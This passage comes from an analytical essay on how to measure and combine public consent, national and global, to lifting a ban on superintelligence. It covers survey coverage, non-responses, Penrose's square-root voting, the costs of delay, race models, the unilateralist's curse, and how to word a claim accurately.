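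Chalfant reports Gallup's result for 34 of 37 countries, but this is only a count of countries, and converting it into a share of humanity requires the percentage for each one. A country could also be counted without a positive majority, for example with 40% positive and 35% negative.

### Countries nobody asked

Missing countries limit a global claim in a way that is easy to calculate. At worst everyone in them is opposed, and at best everyone is in favour:

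Lowest possible share = coverage × share in favour where people were asked

Highest possible share = lowest possible share + (1 − coverage)

If countries with 35% of the world's people are missing and 60% of the rest are in favour, global support could be anywhere from 39% (0.65 × 60%) to 74% (39% + 35%). A headline of "60% of the world" could therefore appear even if a clear majority were not in favour. With data from only the ten countries in the table, the range for global support is 20% to 84%, too wide to show whether most people are in favour.

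Setting aside survey error, a global majority is certain only if the share of the world's population covered by the survey, multiplied by the share of respondents in favour, exceeds one half. If 60% are in favour, the survey must cover just over 83% of the population. The UN's phone survey on climate change covered 87%, so a survey with the same coverage would need about 58% in favour.

These limits are deliberately extreme, since no large country is unanimous about AI. If support in every missing country lay between Brazil's 47% and South Korea's 83%, the global figure would be between 50% and 73%. That range is much more useful, but nobody has checked the assumption behind it for Pakistan, Russia or Ethiopia, and someone who wanted a different answer could choose a different assumption. Anyone making a claim about the world should give the extreme range first and then explain what narrows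 it.

China is the country most worth adding. Its roughly 1.15 billion adults would raise coverage from 36% to 56%, whereas adding the other 15 countries Pew surveyed would raise it only to about 44%. If at least 38% of people in China were in favour, there would be a majority in favour across the ten countries and China combined.

### The two main hosts

Ipsos did survey people in China, and Stanford HAI reports that 84% of respondents there and 38% in the United States were excited by products and services that use AI. This excitement is also a proxy for consent to building superintelligence, but a different one from Pew's, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be combined in one table.

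Support across the two host countries, China and the United States, is about 75% whether they are weighted by total population or by adult population. A rule requiring a majority in each country would not be met, because 38% of Americans said they were excited. Excluding China lowers the result from 75% to 38%, the largest change produced by any choice in this section.

If every country had to consent, the answer would also be no, because of the American figure alone. The two countries have 24% of the world's adults, so worldwide excitement could be anywhere from 18%, if nobody elsewhere is excited, to 94%, if everybody elsewhere is. People who cite the two superpowers as a guide to world opinion are assuming that the other 76% would answer similarly.

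The pooled majority depends on the Chinese figure, which comes from an online survey in a country where about a fifth of people are offline. For a cautious estimate of how far offline people might differ, we can use the gap between heavier and lighter internet users. In *Concern and excitement about AI*, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) found the widest gap in Greece, where 20% of people who were online almost constantly were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of those online less often. If support among offline people in China were lower by the same 32 points, national support would be 78% and pooled support 70%. Even if no offline person there were in favour, pooled support would still be 62%.

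Fear of answering honestly could matter more. The pool keeps its majority as long as true support in China is at least 53%. If people hid their views on AI as much as they hid their views on the regime in Robinson and Tannenberg's experiment, true support in China would be 25 points lower, at 59%, and support in the pool would be 55%. The pool would lose its majority only if both problems applied at full strength, bringing China down to 47% and the pool to 45%. That is unlikely for a question about AI products, but less so for one about superintelligence, where the starting figure might be far from 84%.

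The correction for people offline can be much larger in India. Ipsos (2026) calls its respondents there "Urban Indians", and 82% of them said they understood what AI was. A year earlier, only 46% of Indians told Pew they had heard even a little about it. Just over a third of Indians live in towns and cities. If 80% of an urban sample supported a proposal, and support in the countryside were 32 points lower, national support would be about 60%. The gap between the urban and national figures is equivalent to about 200 million adults, or 3.5 percentage points of a worldwide vote.

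### People who gave no answer

The ten-country table counts people who gave no answer as a no. Leaving them out raises the weighted share from 57% to 68%, and India accounts for most of the change because a quarter of Indians did not answer. If "strong" buy-in means two thirds, the ten countries pass only when those people are left out.

| How the ten countries' answers are counted | Share in favour |
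|---|---|
| No answer counts as no | 57% |
| People who gave no answer left out | 68% |
| India dropped, no answer counts as no | 58% |
| India dropped, people who gave no answer left out | 61% |

India therefore lowers the total slightly under one rule and raises it by seven points under the other. The difference depends almost entirely on how to count the about 270 million Indian adults who gave no answer. A table that showed only the result with and without India would hide this and make India seem unimportant. The United States and Brazil remain just below half under both rules, so the every-country result doesn't change.

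Leaving out people who didn't answer assumes that they would have answered like everyone else in their country. Poushter and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. Older people, people with less education and those who use the internet less were more often mainly concerned, and in several countries these groups were also less likely to answer. As an estimate of how people lean, 68% is therefore probably too high, and 57% is probably too low because some of those who didn't answer would lean in favour if pressed. The 57% is still the better figure for deciding whether to lift a ban, because people who lean in favour only when pressed have not consented.

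Lau and Nugroho explain that Gallup's figures on attitudes also leave out people who have never heard of AI. In Gallup's typical country, 60% approval among the 81% who were asked would be only 49% of all adults. The full World Poll may solve the problem of missing countries, but anyone who uses it to compute results for each electorate will have to include the people who weren't asked in the denominator.

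### The square-root rule

Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and mathematician, proposed in 1946 that nations in a world assembly should have votes in proportion to the square root of their populations. This rule is a compromise between counting countries equally and counting people equally.

His reasoning concerns the chance that one person's vote decides the result. Suppose each country first holds its own vote and then casts all its weight in the assembly for the winning side. If n people vote as if by tossing coins, the chance that one person's vote breaks a tie among the others is about √(2/πn). For South Korea's 45 million adults that is about one in 8,400, and for India's 1.04 billion about one in 40,000. India has 23 times as many adults, but each Indian is still about a fifth as likely as a South Korean to decide their country's vote. Giving India five times South Korea's weight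 in the assembly, instead of 23 times, therefore equalises the influence of individual voters.

| Weights | India's share | United States' share | South Korea's share | Result for the ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 49% | 13% | 2% | 57% |
| Square root of population | 25% | 13% | 5% | 59% |
| Equal | 10% | 10% | 10% | 62% |

Averaging the percentages with these weights barely changes the result. The weights matter more when each country votes as a bloc, which is what Penrose had in mind. Eight of the ten countries are then in favour, with 77% of the square-root weight. If India's public turned against the proposal, the remaining seven would still have 52% under the square-root rule, but only 31% if weight were proportional to population. The square-root rule would therefore stop India from deciding the matter alone, while still giving it more weight than South Korea.

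The square-root rule has two weaknesses here. The first is its assumption that people vote as if each were tossing a coin. If a billion Indians voted that way, the result would nearly always fall within a hundredth of a percentage point of 50%. Real publics lean one way because people hear the same news and share the same worries. Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi checked the assumption against real elections in 2004 and found that results in large electorates are not nearly as close as it predicts. Without that assumption, the case for square roots is weaker, and a bloc's fair weight moves back towards being proportional to its population.

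The other weakness of Penrose's rule is that it is meant for bloc votes, while a survey records each person's answer. Adding up those answers by population already gives everyone equal influence, and square-root weights would make one South Korean count for nearly five Indians. The rule could help to design the council that runs a treaty, where governments vote as blocs, but it has no good use in measuring what the world's people want.

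## Deciding what to do when the electorates disagree

In the invented world's first survey, 60% of people in Arden, the only host country, wanted to lift the ban, but only 49% of people worldwide did. To decide which electorate should prevail, it helps to ask who would suffer if each were wrong.

### Who pays for a mistake

Suppose the host publics agree to a project and a global majority refuses. If the project goes ahead and developers lose control, the people who refused may die along with those who agreed. If developers keep control, the hosts collect most of the profits and taxes, and everyone else depends on them to share. If the project is blocked but would have been safe, the hosts lose that income, and sick people everywhere lose treatments they might have had.

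In the opposite conflict, a global majority agrees and the host publics refuse. This could easily happen, since Americans are among the people most worried about AI. A mistaken refusal would mainly hurt people outside the host countries who wanted the cures and the growth but can't build the technology themselves, while overriding a correct refusal would hurt everyone.

The hosts' refusal needs less protection than the world's. Ending an international ban only permits development, so the US Congress could still forbid it at home after the rest of the world had agreed. People in Brell would have no further way to stop it. A treaty therefore has more reason to give formal force to the world's refusal than to the hosts', unless the project could move to another country once the ban ended.

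### Whether waiting is really reversible

The usual argument for letting a refusal prevail is that humanity can build superintelligence later but can't undo it. Economics has a precise version of this argument. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, quotes three conditions from the economist Anthony Fisher. If people are uncertain about costs and benefits, can expect to learn more with time, and can't reverse one of the choices, then the reversible choice has an extra "option value". It is worth giving up something to keep that option open.

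People are uncertain about superintelligence, but they may not learn much during a ban. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would restrict research on algorithms as well as training. If Ball is right that researchers must build much of a superintelligence to test its safety, a ban would postpone the decision without making it better informed. Scher and colleagues think the time would be useful because research on making AI pursue the aims people intend is still immature. They suggest that the halt should not end until this research has a years-long record of success. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* adds that a moratorium would give people time to address other problems, such as AI-enabled coups and permanent mass unemployment.

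The argument also understates the irreversible losses that a ban could cause. Sunstein observes that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way, and that every option may carry serious irreversible losses. For example, cutting fossil fuels to limit climate change may lead to more nuclear power, which has lasting risks. Similarly, someone who dies of cancer during a ban cannot benefit from any cure developed later. The ban could also become permanent, or it could end after years of progress in chips had made a sudden and dangerous leap in AI possible.

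Some effects of delaying superintelligence can't be undone, but a mistaken delay would still leave people alive to change their minds, and extinction would not. This difference justifies requiring more support for building than for waiting, but it doesn't justify waiting however much harm the delay causes.

### What delay costs, and whom

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) argues that a superintelligence under human control could prevent most of the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur each day. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 with it. Launching it immediately then raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If it added only 20 years, through better medicine, the limit would be about 33%.

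These figures compare launching now with never launching, whereas FLI proposes a ban that can end. In Bostrom's later models, the danger falls during a delay. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the danger starts very high and safety work is slow. Where possible, he would pause after developers have a capable system but before they release it, so that researchers could study the system itself. These models assume that one person in 40 dies each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about one person in 130 each year, so the models overstate the deaths from a short delay roughly threefold.

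A simpler calculation uses the real death rate, which is about 62 million people a year, or 0.75% of humanity. If a year of research cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, waiting that year would save 83 million lives on average, while 62 million people would die in the meantime. If the risk fell only to 9.5%, waiting would save fewer people than died that year. Like Bostrom's models, this counts only people alive today. It also assumes, generously, that superintelligence would end all deaths at once.

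Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should want superintelligence launched earlier, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Poorer countries have younger populations, but he finds that people there can still expect fewer remaining years on average than people in rich countries. Anyone who gives priority to the worst off should then accept more risk to avoid delay. But poor people would gain only if the developer countries shared the results, and he leaves aside whether they would.

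Bostrom is describing what would benefit people, which may differ from what they would agree to. He compares superintelligence to risky heart surgery, but surgeons need a patient's consent even when the operation is clearly worthwhile. He acknowledges that people may judge the danger differently, or may care more about their grandchildren than about themselves. Haggstrom's *full speed ahead* shows how widely benefit and agreement can differ. At 58 he has less time to wait than most people, but he calls the case for speed abhorrent and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. If delay really harms Nigerians more than Americans, that is a good reason to ask Nigerians what they want rather than let Americans decide for them.

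### When one host refuses and another proceeds

If the public in one host country refuses, that may change who builds superintelligence without preventing it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The public that refused would then face the same danger with less influence over the project.

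President Trump has cited China as a reason not to slow down. American voters seem less convinced. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about eight in ten Americans said it was very or extremely important for their government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. But support for stricter rules may not extend to a halt, which is a much stronger measure and could let a rival build superintelligence alone, a worse outcome than losing a lead.

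A public could instead refuse to build superintelligence on the condition that the rival country stops too. Whether governments would keep such a bargain depends on what each could gain by cheating.

### Whether self-interest could produce a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) argues that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests. Two of its seven authors, including Aguirre, work at FLI. In the paper's model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If developers lose control, both states suffer a harm, C. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. The model also includes the size of the leader's head start and the degree of technological uncertainty.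 Greater uncertainty makes speed matter less.

For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, the paper's formulas give these results.

| Cost of losing control (a safe win is worth 1) | What the two states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race |
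| Above about 8.9 | Both pause, whatever they expect |

When one state is well ahead, there may also be a range in which the leader pauses while the other state races to overtake it. A smaller prize makes cooperation easier. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the two boundaries drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2. In every version, a state must fear catastrophe much more to stop alone than to stop with its rival.

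Pausing has oddly few drawbacks in the model. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no danger and no loss from the delay. The model therefore describes careful development rather than a prohibition, and it omits the deaths that worry Bostrom. A single number sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it, so the authors can't vary them separately. They admit that a race unfolds over time, that more competitors would probably make pausing harder, and that states are not single rational actors. The model includes no publics, and each government weighs only the harm to itself, so deaths in other countries don't affect its decision. The authors offer signs that concern is growing, but they don't estimate whether the cost that governments perceive has passed 1.6.

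In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model how two competing firms decide when to stop racing, and suggest that the results may also apply to the United States and China. If each side sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, neither goes beyond a definite point. If each side learns too slowly that the other has stopped, neither may ever stop. With too little trust, both race until there is a disaster. Faster detection can do harm at first, because it tempts each side to wait for the other to stop. A rival can easily see the result of a public vote, but not whether the laboratories obeyed it, so a conditional refusal would need inspectors.

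### The unilateralist's curse

Even governments that cared equally about everyone might build superintelligence too soon. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several agents who honestly estimate whether an action would do good, each with a random error. If any of them can act alone, the action happens whenever the most optimistic agent favors it. Suppose the action would do harm as large as a typical error. A single agent would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time, while at least one of four agents would do so about 50% of the time.

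Each additional host therefore adds to the danger, even if it is as careful as the others. The problem reverses when anyone can block a project, because the most pessimistic estimate decides. The curse is a reason to let other countries restrain a lone host, but also a reason not to give every country a veto.

A majority vote helps in both cases. With five agents, it would cut the chance of the harmful action from 58% to about 3% if their errors were independent. Governments that read the same research would make some of the same mistakes, so a vote would reduce the risk less.

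Bostrom and colleagues mostly discuss a vote among those able to act, who are easy to identify. They note that this leaves out other people whom the action would affect. They add that the vote may be biased towards action, because anyone who thought the technology too dangerous may never have developed the ability to use it. A country that stayed out of the AI race for that reason would have no vote in a host-country electorate. They also suggest excluding any agent that would ignore an unwelcome result, which would be a fair condition to impose on hosts.

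*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support the warning about unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues partly concede this, acknowledging that dissenters and visionaries have often brought progress that most of their contemporaries opposed. But the historical record may understate the danger, because it includes only mistakes that humanity survived.

### Using more than one electorate

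A treaty could combine electorates instead of choosing one.

| Who decides | Hosts agree, world refuses | World agrees, hosts refuse | What the rule gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts, after consulting the world | Ban ends | Ban stays | Outsiders' power to refuse |
| The world, with protections for dissenting countries | Ban stays | Ban ends | Hosts' power to keep the ban in place elsewhere |
| Hosts and the world must both agree | Ban stays | Ban stays | The benefits of a safe project when either is too cautious |

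Hosts would accept the first rule most readily, because it leaves the decision with them. The treaty could require them to publish the worldwide result before deciding and to explain any decision that departs from it. Outsiders could still end up like Lithuania, which objected to the Belarusian reactor but could not stop it.

If the global public decides, no safeguard can protect dissenting countries if superintelligence causes extinction. It is more realistic to protect them against domination, for example by giving them a share in controlling the project and places for their inspectors inside it. The treaty could also require a majority of countries as well as a majority of people, much as Switzerland requires both voters and cantons to approve changes to its constitution. In the invented world's second survey, 53.8% of people and two of the three countries were in favour, so this rule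 would end the ban even though Brell, where most people live, was opposed.

Any rule that counts people must also fix the number of people in advance. Forethought warns that advanced AI could let a country create vast numbers of digital citizens and outvote everyone else. It therefore proposes a coalition in which each country's share of the votes is fixed. The members would renegotiate the whole arrangement after a set number of years. Forethought admits that fixed shares could eventually become very unfair.

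Benefit-sharing can accompany any of these rules. The treaty might keep the ban in place until the hosts had guaranteed other countries a share of the income and access to new medicines. This would partly answer Bostrom's concern for the poor. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, it would also make a mutual pause easier by shrinking the winner's advantage. But it would make consent less free, and so less meaningful, since people who badly need medicine may accept a danger that richer people would refuse. Hosts should also pay a substantial part of what they promise into a common fund before the launch, while other countries can still hold them to it.

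Requiring consent from both the developer countries' publics and the global public is the best rule, because extinction would be much worse than a mistaken delay. Setting a fixed date for another vote would limit the delay if voters were too cautious. Negotiators would have to add both provisions to the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, because their suggested conditions for lifting the halt include no public vote.

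### Choosing the electorate after seeing the polls

None of these rules works if someone can choose the electorate after seeing the results. After the first survey in the invented world, a developer could accurately cite Arden's figures and announce that "the public" consents, while a campaigner could accurately cite the figures for all three countries and announce that "humanity" does not. If the hosts and the world were each equally likely to agree or refuse, independently of each other, someone who chose between them afterwards could report consent three times out of four. Someone looking for a refusal could report one just as often, and more often if they could also choose the every-country electorate.

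Serious scholars can also be tempted to choose voters by how they would vote. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A vote among the people with access to the papers would probably have forbidden the leak. They suggest that a broader group of voters might avoid this unwelcome conclusion. There may be good reasons to count outsiders, but those reasons have to apply whichever way the outsiders would vote.

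A published claim is most clearly suspect when its headline refers to a larger public than the survey covered. The abstract by Roussel and colleagues refers to a rising "global perception" of the risk, but the opinion polls they cite are American. The title of the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* correctly names the public surveyed. A claim is also suspect if a large country is missing without explanation, if it uses an average across countries instead of a share of people, or if a threshold first appears alongside the result. The best check is whether the author named the electorate before the survey and would have accepted the opposite answer.

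### Wording an accurate claim

An accurate claim of consent names the electorate and says when somebody chose it. It gives the question, the threshold, the coverage and the share in favour out of everyone interviewed, and it reports any electorate that disagreed. For the second survey in the invented world, it could read:

> "Before the survey, the treaty's members agreed to count everyone in Arden, Brell and Corin equally and to require more than half to be in favour. We asked people in all three countries whether to lift the ban on superintelligence, and 53.8% said yes. We counted people who gave no answer as not in favour. A majority was in favour in Arden, the only host country (60%), and in Corin (70%), but not in Brell (48%). This is therefore the consent of a majority of people but not of every country."
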